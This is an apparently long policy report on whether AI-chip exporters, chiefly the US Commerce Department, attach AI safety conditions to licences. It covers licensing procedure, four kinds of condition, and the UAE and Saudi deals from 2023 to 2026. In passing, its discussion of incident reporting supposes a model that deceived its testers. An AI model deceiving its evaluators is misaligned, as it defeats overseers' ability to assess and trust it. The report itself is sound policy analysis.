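# Will governments that export AI chips attach safety conditions to the sales?

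## What counts as a safety condition on a chip sale

AI chips are processors built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 and GB300. A developer needs tens of thousands of them to build a leading model, and most countries cannot make them. Governments that control the supply can therefore attach conditions to sales. Since 2023 the United States has asked, deal by deal, for investment, a share of revenue, reduced ties to China and protection against smuggling. Whether it or any other exporter will also ask recipients to develop, test and deploy AI safely depends partly on what counts as such a demand and partly on what conditions an export licence can include.

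### Why a few governments can set terms

Companies in several countries help make advanced AI chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of them in the United States. TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan with lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the countries US officials would have to reach agreement with on any common standard for such chips. Each of these governments can license exports from its own territory, and the United States also claims authority over chips made abroad.

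The United States controls chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods with both civilian and military uses and are written and enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011), the regulations cover a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a direct product. Taiwanese chip factories use American design software and production equipment, so US rules apply to an H200 even if it never enters the United States.

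BIS applies the rule to AI chips whatever their destination, but to satellite equipment only when it is bound for listed countries. BIS kept the worldwide scope for AI chips when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A foreign designer gains little by ordering its own chips from the same factory, because fabricators must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip. Exporters must still check a covered item's classification, destination, buyer and intended use to determine whether they need a licence.

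### Country groups and licence exceptions

BIS's *Part 738* introduces the Commerce Control List, which names the items BIS controls. AI chips fall mainly under entry 3A090. BIS also sorts destinations into lettered country groups, and a country can belong to several. Three groups matter most for AI chips. D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 contains countries that raise missile technology concerns, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send AI chips to any of these groups or to five other countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a risk of diversion in those five, meaning that chips, or access to them, could pass to someone not allowed to have them. Buyers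 there with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a supplier needs a licence to deliver them anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent capacity abroad on chips it could not buy. The November 2026 rule closed much of that gap by requiring a licence for data centres that supply such companies in volume.

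Licence requirements also limit where BIS can attach conditions. An ordinary German company that buys AI chips for its own use needs no licence, so BIS has nothing to attach conditions to. The United States can therefore extract terms most easily from countries it trusts less.

BIS's *Part 740* defines a licence exception as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence. The exporter checks that it qualifies and ships without applying. One exception still in force, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets private companies located outside country group D:5 and Macau, and with no parent company in either, receive AI chips to develop, produce or store such chips, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained. It does not cover a company that wants to train models on them. A footnote in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* opens one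 exception in the United Arab Emirates only to approved entities. In 2024 BIS also created a trusted-buyer status for data centres that meet certain prerequisites. A government could therefore write a safety condition into individual licences, an exception, or the entry requirements for trusted status.

### The life of a licence

Suppose an American supplier wants to send 50,000 chips to a Malaysian company that runs data centres and trains its own models. The supplier files an application describing the chips, the parties and the intended use. Under *Part 750*, its licensing rules, BIS has nine days to act, usually by referring the case to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite its basis in statute and regulation. A department that sends no recommendation in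 time counts as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that loses can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. A former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, described the process as closed-door and conceded that this does not help companies judge which transactions to pursue.

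BIS is supposed to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but certain negotiations pause that deadline, and conditions largely take shape during them. The deadline can pause while the applicant considers conditions that BIS has proposed. It also pauses when BIS would otherwise refuse the application and the State Department asks the recipient's government for a promise about how the chips will be used. In the ordinary procedure, a foreign state takes on an obligation alongside the companies by making this promise, called a government-to-government assurance. If BIS intends to deny an application, its letter to the applicant must state what changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider, and the applicant then has 20 days to respond.

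In practice, licensing is slower and depends more on individual officials than the regulation suggests. According to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, chip-industry licences for allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, compared with an overall average of 38 days in fiscal 2023. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the bureau's operations accepted that political control had tightened but denied that it had caused a backlog. If the first account is right, the conditions on a large chip sale depend heavily on what a few appointees care about.

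The BIS licence covers only the chips, uses and parties in the application, up to a fixed quantity and value, and generally lasts four years. The supplier is responsible for every condition except those that BIS directs at another party. The supplier must inform the Malaysian company in writing of the conditions that apply to it, and BIS can require a signed acknowledgement.

Agreed conditions are sometimes missing from the final licence. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, cites Defense Department officials who said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged five removals and said the conditions had repeated assurances the exporter had already given, or had concerned items and uses outside the application. Defense officials discovered the changes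 only when they searched old licences for precedents. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult before removing conditions, but a department that secures a model-testing requirement in committee would still be wise to check that the final licence includes it.

Monitoring is limited. BIS carries out end-use checks, some before it grants a licence and some after shipment, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. GAO counted 1,509 checks in 2023 and 37,943 licence applications, or roughly one check for every 25 applications. Those figures cover all goods, and BIS may well check a shipment of 50,000 AI chips more closely than most. But counting servers doesn't show an inspector what a model trained on them can do.

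BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and it can order the return of a shipment in transit. If the supplier made a false statement in its application, the licence is void from the day of issue. Revocation achieves much less once the chips are running in Malaysia. The pressure then comes from penalties, the deliveries the buyer is still waiting for, and the threat of being added to the Entity List, which names parties BIS believes are acting against US national security or foreign policy. CNAS has proposed building chips that stop working without a periodically renewed key, which would give an exporter some control after delivery. However, CNAS warned that existing versions of the technology could not yet withstand a well-resourced attacker.

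If BIS relaxes a control enough that the same chips could go to the same buyer without a licence, the conditions on the original licence no longer bind the exporter or the buyer. A promise about testing models would then lapse, even if the buyer was still training models on the chips.

### The four kinds of condition

Part 750 does not list the subjects a condition may cover. In practice, exporters' demands fall into four kinds, and a hypothetical licence for the Malaysian company's 50,000 chips could include all four.

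| Kind | What the exporter is after | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Money for the exporting country | "For every dollar it spends on the 50,000 chips, the buyer shall invest one dollar in data centres in the United States within three years." |
| Strategic | The recipient's alignment against a rival | "Before the first delivery, the buyer shall remove all Chinese-made servers and network equipment from the site." |
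| Security | Protection of chips, computing power and model weights from theft and from barred parties | "The buyer shall keep all 50,000 chips at the listed address, count them each quarter, and give remote access only to the customers named in Annex A." |
| Safety | Care in how the recipient develops, tests or deploys AI | "Before the buyer releases any model trained on more than 10,000 of the chips, an independent evaluator shall test whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. If it can, the buyer shall not release it." |

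Only the safety clause would bar the Malaysian company from training and publishing a system that helps people make pathogens. The company could do that and still meet the other conditions by investing every required dollar, removing every Chinese server and never losing a chip.

Real clauses are longer and harder to classify. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for case-by-case approval of H200-class sales to China, is a useful example because its terms are public. Its security conditions require the exporter to describe the buyer's physical security, submit the buyer's procedures for screening its customers, and list certain remote users. The exporter must also show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and that the computing power it sends to China and Macau is at most half of what it has shipped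 to US customers in the same product. These limits don't fit easily into any of the four kinds, because they restrict the sale and require nothing of the recipient. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, usually by sampling, to check that the chips perform as the exporter declared, but BIS requires no evaluation of any model that the buyer trains.

### Borderline cases

Some clauses could fit under two headings, so the number of safety conditions depends on how one sorts them. The most workable approach is to classify each clause by what the recipient has to do and record the exporter's reasons separately. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS's rule of November 2026, justifies its limits on rented computing by citing models that could help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyber-espionage and disinformation. A safety researcher might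 give the same reasons. But the rule governs who may use the chips and lets permitted users train whatever they like, so it belongs under security.

Bans on weapons work also count as security conditions rather than safety conditions, though they are a closer call. Under the H200 rule, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons end use, which literally limits what the recipient does with AI. But a recipient can comply by having no weapons programme, without finding out whether the chatbot it sells to the public would assist someone else's programme. Export controls contained bans like this long before anyone worried about AI models.

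A duty to guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, is harder to classify. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, usually without the safeguards its developer put around it, so AI companies treat theft of weights as a safety problem. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, called for stronger protection of weights as models became more dangerous. Governments make a similar demand for a different reason, to keep a rival from getting the model. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has since rescinded, would have put export controls on the weights of some closed models (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) contains the text). A duty to guard weights is best counted as a security condition that incidentally serves safety, because it protects against theft but doesn't stop the recipient from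 building and selling a dangerous model of its own.

One version of the clause is close to being a safety condition. If an H200 buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to users whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that would stop a Chinese developer from publishing such weights openly, and whether to publish weights is a central decision about deployment. BIS probably did not have safety in mind, since it does not discuss open release in its explanation of the rule and the surrounding clauses all concern barred parties. But the clause shows that an exporting government can restrict how a recipient deploys its models without requiring any safety tests.

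Human-rights clauses raise the opposite problem. A promise not to use the chips for mass surveillance plainly governs deployment, but it addresses a government that deliberately misuses a system that works as intended, and no one has to evaluate the system to keep the promise. It therefore seems better to note such clauses separately than to add them to the safety total. Not everyone will share this judgement. CNAS lists mass surveillance alongside cyberattacks and novel biological weapons as things irresponsible actors could do with advanced AI. Readers who take that view can add the human-rights clauses to the total.

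Whether a duty to report incidents is a safety condition depends on how the licence defines "incident". Suppose the invented licence requires the Malaysian company to report incidents within 72 hours. That duty is a security condition if "incident" means a missing server, a break-in or an unlisted customer, but it is a safety condition if the definition includes a model that deceived its testers or gave a user working instructions for a toxin. If the licence does not define the word, the company will in practice report on hardware, because BIS's staff and procedures deal with diversion. It also matters who receives the reports, because an office that cannot assess a safety incident can do little with a report of one.

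### Five questions for comparing deals

Whether a chip sale carries a safety condition depends on the exact wording of the exporter's demands. Officials and companies often call a deal "secure" or "responsible" when its terms concern only the custody of the chips.

A safety condition can apply to an exporter, a foreign company or a foreign government, and each can take on different obligations. A company that only rents out chips may not know what its customers train on them, so its promise to test models would mean little unless its contracts required those customers to do the testing.

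BIS publishes its rules, but individual licences generally stay confidential. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of the BIS under secretary in the first Trump administration, praised the bureau in the Transport Topics report for choosing confidential, case-by-case requirements in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Deals of this kind may therefore include safety conditions even though none is publicly known.

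*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that chip controls rely on an ability to verify end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and block access through the cloud, but don't themselves provide any of these abilities. Classifiers that use data on power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, though nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to hide it. Even a perfect classifier would show only that training is under way, so to verify a safety condition, an inspector needs access to the model or to the results of tests on it.

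If a chip goes missing in breach of a sale's conditions, a regulator can respond by withholding the next shipment, and the buyer will understand why. The buyer can more easily dispute whether a late or unconvincing safety evaluation is a breach, and an exporter that is counting on that buyer's investment has a reason to accept the buyer's argument.

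## Chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, 2023 to 2026

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and large sovereign wealth funds, and both governments want to use them to build data centres. They depend on the United States for the chips. Rules from the Biden years required US government approval for every sale of advanced AI chips to either country, so US officials could set conditions and withhold approval until they were met. Over three years and two administrations, they asked for many things, from the scrapping of Chinese servers to the financing of data centres in the United States. The public term closest to AI safety was a promise of "responsible AI" in an agreement between two companies.

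### G42 and its Chinese partners

Most of the Emirati story involves G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and the government treats the company as a national champion. A US House committee found that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research, according to *Scoop*, a December 2024 Axios article on the company's chip supply.

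In 2023 BIS and G42 reached an understanding that G42 would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). This was a purely strategic condition, since G42 had to replace one country's technology with another's. The officials probably had leaks to China in mind too, but the arrangement as reported concerned G42's business partners, not its handling of chips. BIS obtained it by threatening penalties, before it had granted anything.

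The fullest account of what G42 then did is *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by four scholars from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who visited the country in late 2024, partly with the Emirati embassy's help. G42 told them it had sold its stakes in the Chinese firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. But Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the Chinese investments had passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon. G42 also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware, some of it Huawei's, that it valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though a representative admitted that a sizeable part of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched the Huawei equipment being removed. It was much easier for an American visitor to confirm that the servers were gone than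 to establish who in Abu Dhabi still profited from the shares.

The scholars also learned what the Emiratis wanted in exchange. One official resented that the UAE was in country group D:4, alongside Yemen and Pakistan. Another said the government hesitated to cut more ties with China until Washington explained what the UAE would have to do to move to a better group.

### What Microsoft and G42 promised

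In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform onto Microsoft's cloud. The deal was backed by the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which wrote it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

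The companies have not published the agreement, but Microsoft's announcement describes two commitments that bear on AI safety. Under the first, the companies would apply "world-class best practices" to ensure that they developed and deployed AI securely and responsibly. The announcement does not name the practices, and it mentions no tests, dangerous capabilities or outside evaluators. Under the second, the companies would comply with US and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. This commitment requires nothing beyond what those laws require, and in April 2024 neither the United States nor the UAE had a general statute on AI safety.

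Microsoft's deal with G42 forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, according to a September 2024 Semafor article cited by CSIS. G42 must also get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or with militaries. Contractors for the US Department of Defense audited the data centres for breaches that China could exploit. The audits and the permission rule are security conditions, while the surveillance ban is a human-rights clause. The ban addressed a real concern, because G42 had reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, an Emirati firm that had spied on journalists and activists and dissolved after a scandal in 2019.

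The "responsible AI" language is the only condition in the Gulf record whose subject is safety, but there is no public information about what G42 had to do differently. It seems fairest to count it as a safety commitment of unknown content.

Microsoft was the party best placed to enforce the responsible-AI promise, because it had the contract, a seat on G42's board and control of the cloud that G42 was coming to rely on. But it had also just invested $1.5 billion in G42 and hoped to make the UAE a regional hub for its services, so it had much to lose from a quarrel over model testing. According to Microsoft's account of who the parties were, US officials had no contract to enforce. They could refuse or revoke export licences, but this would have been a strong sanction only if they treated a breach of the promise as a reason to use it. No reported licence term refers to the promise.

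Even a strict export licence might not have covered G42's own models. Axios noted that in 2024 the company was training Jais, its Arabic and English language model, at data centres in the United States, on machines from the American chip designer Cerebras. Developers can avoid safety conditions attached to exports by training this way, because the chips never leave the exporting country and so never need a licence.

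### The licence of 2024

BIS approved the first advanced chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE in September 2024. The licence came to light that December, when Axios reported its main conditions from people with knowledge of the deal:

- Microsoft had to keep out personnel from arms-embargoed countries, including China, and anyone on the Entity List or under US Treasury sanctions.
- The restriction extended to people physically in China and to employees of any organisation with its headquarters there.
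- Nobody could use the facility to train models for people from arms-embargoed countries.

The last of these mentions model training, but it depends on who the customer is, so it isn't a safety condition. An Emirati or French customer could have trained any model in the same building.

According to documents G42 showed the CSIS scholars, the licence requirements for its data centres included inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring and a duty to tell BIS of any non-compliance. G42 had also voluntarily adopted more than a hundred controls from a US government catalogue of security and privacy measures, and it made extra checks on its customers, especially those who train frontier models. As far as the documents show, these checks established only who the customers were. Since G42 was already identifying the customers whose work carries the most risk, a licence could also have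 required it to find out what they were building.

The scholars, who toured one of the data centres, found no evidence against the companies' claim that security there matched typical US commercial standards, but they doubted that such standards would withstand an attack by a state. A G42 executive said that compliance was raising costs and losing the company customers to less regulated rivals, and asked the United States to impose the same requirements on companies everywhere. Safety conditions would presumably meet the same objection.

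CSIS suggested in its report that export conditions could secure commitments to "the responsible development and deployment of AI" as well as better cybersecurity. So the idea was circulating in Washington when the Trump administration took over the negotiations in January 2025.

### The framework of May 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, just after the Commerce Department announced the end of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments agreed on a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" and unveiled a campus of data centres with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce described it in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would help operate it.

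The official texts gave no number of chips. Sources told Reuters that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies operating in the country. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so the full campus would need about five years' supply at that rate.

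In return, the UAE accepted an unusually large commercial condition. It would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House. Emirati leaders had separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, with strong protections against diversion. This security condition reaches further than any promise from G42 because the obligation falls on the Emirati state.

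The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) addresses safety only through the word "responsibly", in a reference to "robust US security standards and other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". This wording applies to the infrastructure, and a data centre can meet every standard of that kind whatever models it runs. Two weeks later, the Emirati ambassador in Washington went a little further. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) wrote that the new capacity would deliver "safe, secure and broadly beneficial AI", but he was describing the purpose of the campus and attached no duty to it.

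The framework did create arrangements that could be used to impose a safety condition. According to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*, the two governments would jointly regulate access to the campus's computing power and reserve it for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other customers. They also promised to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress, MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* reported. The governments could ask applicants for their safety evaluations before granting access.

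### Licences withheld until the money was firm

No chips were shipped for months. In July 2025 Middle East Eye, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that US officials feared Chinese access to the chips and were weighing whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon. Particle.news' *NvidiaUAE AI Chip Deal Stalled as U.S. Ties Export Approval to Investments*, a digest of press reports, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also would not approve the exports until the Emirati investments in the United States were final. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in an online journal of law and security policy, likewise relays that Commerce authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its pledges.

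BIS was slow with many chip licences in 2025, including those for allies, so one cannot attribute the whole delay to the investment demand. Still, this is the clearest instance in the Gulf of an exporter enforcing a condition. Commerce demanded investment, held back chips worth billions of dollars while Nvidia's chief executive was privately angry, and relented after the recipient acted. No report describes officials delaying a Gulf licence over how G42 tested its models.

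In October 2025 BIS issued the first licences under the framework, approving several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for US customers, including Oracle, to use in projects in the UAE. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) first reported the approvals. Having American companies operate the chips, instead of handing them to the Emirati state, was itself a way to manage the risk of diversion.

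### 35,000 chips each

On 19 November 2025, G42 and Humain, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, each received US approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. G42 had hoped for 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years.

The approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department disclosed almost nothing else about the requirements. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that the parties were still settling the details when they announced the deal. The Middle East Institute urged the department to publish the requirements so that companies would know what to build. The topics it wanted public standards to cover included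 the physical security of sites, cybersecurity, and leakage to restricted countries, but not the safety of models.

The available clues suggest that the unpublished terms do not include a safety condition, though "reporting" could cover dangerous capabilities or a model that misbehaved. G42 said that its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips and that BIS had approved it. Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 receives US approval for advanced artificial intelligence chip exports* repeats the claim without describing what the system contains. In February 2026 G42 announced a stronger version. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who also led Pax Silica, Washington's coalition on AI supply chains, praised its "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications" before a House committee. He said it would let American policymakers see that nobody was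 improperly accessing G42's clusters. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes G42's summary, which refers to securing the export, deployment and stewardship of the semiconductors.

Helberg also called the scheme voluntary. G42 was offering more verification than anyone had publicly required, in the hope of better treatment, and its offer covered exactly what US officials had been pressing it about since 2023. If those officials had asked about model evaluations instead, G42 might well have volunteered those. The November terms soon had wider influence, since officials modelled a draft worldwide rule on the Gulf deals in March 2026.

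Delivery took longer. Humain had at least some of its chips in December 2025. The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026) describes a shipment received on 8 May 2026 as the UAE's first of Nvidia's advanced chips. This presumably means the first for G42's own use, because Microsoft had held a licence since 2024. By then the United States was at war with Iran, and Iranian drones and missiles had struck data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," Ambassador Al Otaiba said of the UAE's reliance on American technology.

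### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS gave the UAE the better country group it had wanted. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, removed the country from D:4 and from D:3, a group for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and added it to A:5, which consists largely of close US allies. The UAE is an unusual member because it belongs to none of the four international export control regimes, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out. BIS compensated for this by trusting named organisations rather than the whole country.

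BIS still requires a licence to send AI chips to the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user is either a government agency or on a new list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for AI chips after 10 July 2026 | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not required | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Not required | Lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
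| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not required | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Required, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | None |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and all other companies | Required, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The rule does not limit how many chips a listed buyer may import, and it contains no duty to count them, report on them or restrict who enters the building. Those duties were in the licences, and a licence's conditions lapse once the buyer no longer needs one. On a plain reading, the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" therefore stopped binding G42 less than eight months after Commerce announced them, even for chips it had already received. The conditions on Microsoft's 2024 licence lapsed in the same way. If the confidential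 terms included a safety condition, it lapsed too.

G42 may keep its tracking system running, though it would now be doing so by choice. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the compliance frameworks that Emirati companies built for earlier approvals to shape what US officials look for in future applicants (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026)).

Three legal constraints survived. The first is the expiry date. G42 and Core42 keep their place on the list after 6 April 2027 if they have "become U.S. companies", and otherwise must apply again. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS does not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The requirement is best read as a strategic condition, and a far-reaching one, because it would make the UAE's national champion in AI an American company.

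Second, a company that wants to join the list needs approval from the Secretary of Commerce, who has 30 days to decide in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. Under the Federal Register text, the grounds for a decision are US national security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". Commerce could interpret these broadly enough to include a poor record on AI safety, but it isn't required to consider one. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role.

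A place on the list does not override part 744 of the regulations, which restricts exports for particular uses and users, such as weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List. BIS did, however, lift certain missile-related limits to help the UAE's drone programmes. In November 2026, BIS added its new limits on rented computing to part 744, so they appear to bind G42 as they bind everyone else. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers chips an operator already holds, if it later begins to rent out computing power above the threshold to companies headquartered in China. Operators that were already doing so got 90 days to obtain a licence. The new limits restored part of what the July rule had removed. But the 2024 licence had barred all model training for people from arms-embargoed countries, whereas a Chinese company can still rent computing power below the threshold in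 Abu Dhabi without a licence.

BIS estimated that the July rule would reduce licence applications by about 50 a year and save $950 in paperwork. Each of those applications would have given BIS a chance to set terms.

### What the United States received for it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the press release for the rule, justifies it mainly on defence grounds, citing the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule adds that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, has over $1 trillion invested in the United States and runs an effective export control system, with a BIS officer stationed in the country. The press release records one renewed promise, the UAE's investment commitments under the 2025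 framework, including the matching data centres. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, also linked the decision to Iran and to revenue for American technology companies.

Just Security argues that Washington gave away its control over computing power and asked for very little in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments, and it offered no visible concession on its relations with China or Russia. Ending the licences removed limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres. US officials would see less activity in the Gulf and have less authority to intervene, which could make it harder to protect model weights from theft. The rule also encourages companies to build critical infrastructure within easy range of Iranian missiles.

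Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary inaccurate and said the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He could argue that a company that may lose its privileges in April 2027 has a strong reason to avoid a scandal before then, and that an American-owned G42 would be easier for US officials to supervise.

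The November rule narrowed the opening for Chinese customers, so that part of the Just Security argument is out of date. The rest holds up well against the text. The government's reasons for favouring the UAE are strong ones in wartime, but nearly everything it cited had already happened or was already owed. The Emiratis had fought alongside the United States, invested their money and signed the matching commitment a year earlier. The rule rewarded this past help without securing any new conduct. Officials who wanted terms on security or safety would have needed to ask for them before granting the reward. They can still ask next April, when G42's approval runs out, or sooner, because BIS can amend the list without a public comment period.

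### The cryptocurrency stake

Before the approvals of November 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a $500 million stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. MGX, which the sheikh also heads, used the firm's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The July rule then provided for a favourable review of MGX.

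Critics allege that the money influenced policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and called for Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article carried by ChinaTechNews.com. Just Security writes more cautiously that the family's financial ties "may also have helped". Neither account identifies a decision that an official changed because of the payments. The sequence of events also doesn't fit the allegation neatly. The approval of November 2025 let G42 buy only about a third of the chips it had wanted for a single year, and at most a first batch, of unstated size, had reached it before the July rule. The allegation still matters for safety conditions because an exporter's bargaining power depends on officials who are willing to refuse a sale, and private business between the buyer and the President's family gives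 them a reason to hesitate.

### Saudi Arabia on the older terms

Saudi Arabia did not receive the same upgrade. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that no other state in the Middle East, including Israel, has the UAE's status. Humain, the Saudi company, still needs licences for its chips, so the unpublished requirements of November 2025 should still apply to it after they have stopped applying to its Emirati rival. Just Security doubts that the difference can last and expects Riyadh to ask for the same treatment. Morgan Lewis thinks that if Washington agrees, it will use the Emirati rule as the template.

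In October 2026 Humain expanded its arrangement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, 50 of them for an American customer it did not name (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). A requirement that Humain test models would not cover those 50 megawatts unless Humain's contract extended it to the American customer.

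## Two attempts at a worldwide licensing rule

BIS set the Gulf terms country by country, but it has also twice drafted terms for almost every country at once. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, ranked countries by trust and capped what most of them could buy. BIS never enforced it. In early 2026 the Trump administration drafted a rule that ranked orders by size and tied the largest to investment in the United States. BIS withdrew that draft about two weeks after sending it for review. Both rules would have given BIS a say over buyers in countries such as Poland, where companies ordinarily need no licence, so they are good evidence of what American officials would ask for if they could set terms for nearly everyone.

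### Three groups of countries

BIS's Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement according to where the buyer and its parent company were based. It was most lenient towards eighteen allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were included (Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The other eight allies were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company located and headquartered in this group could buy chips without a licence once it had certified, among other things, that it would not rent out enough computing power for a company from outside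 the group to train a frontier model.

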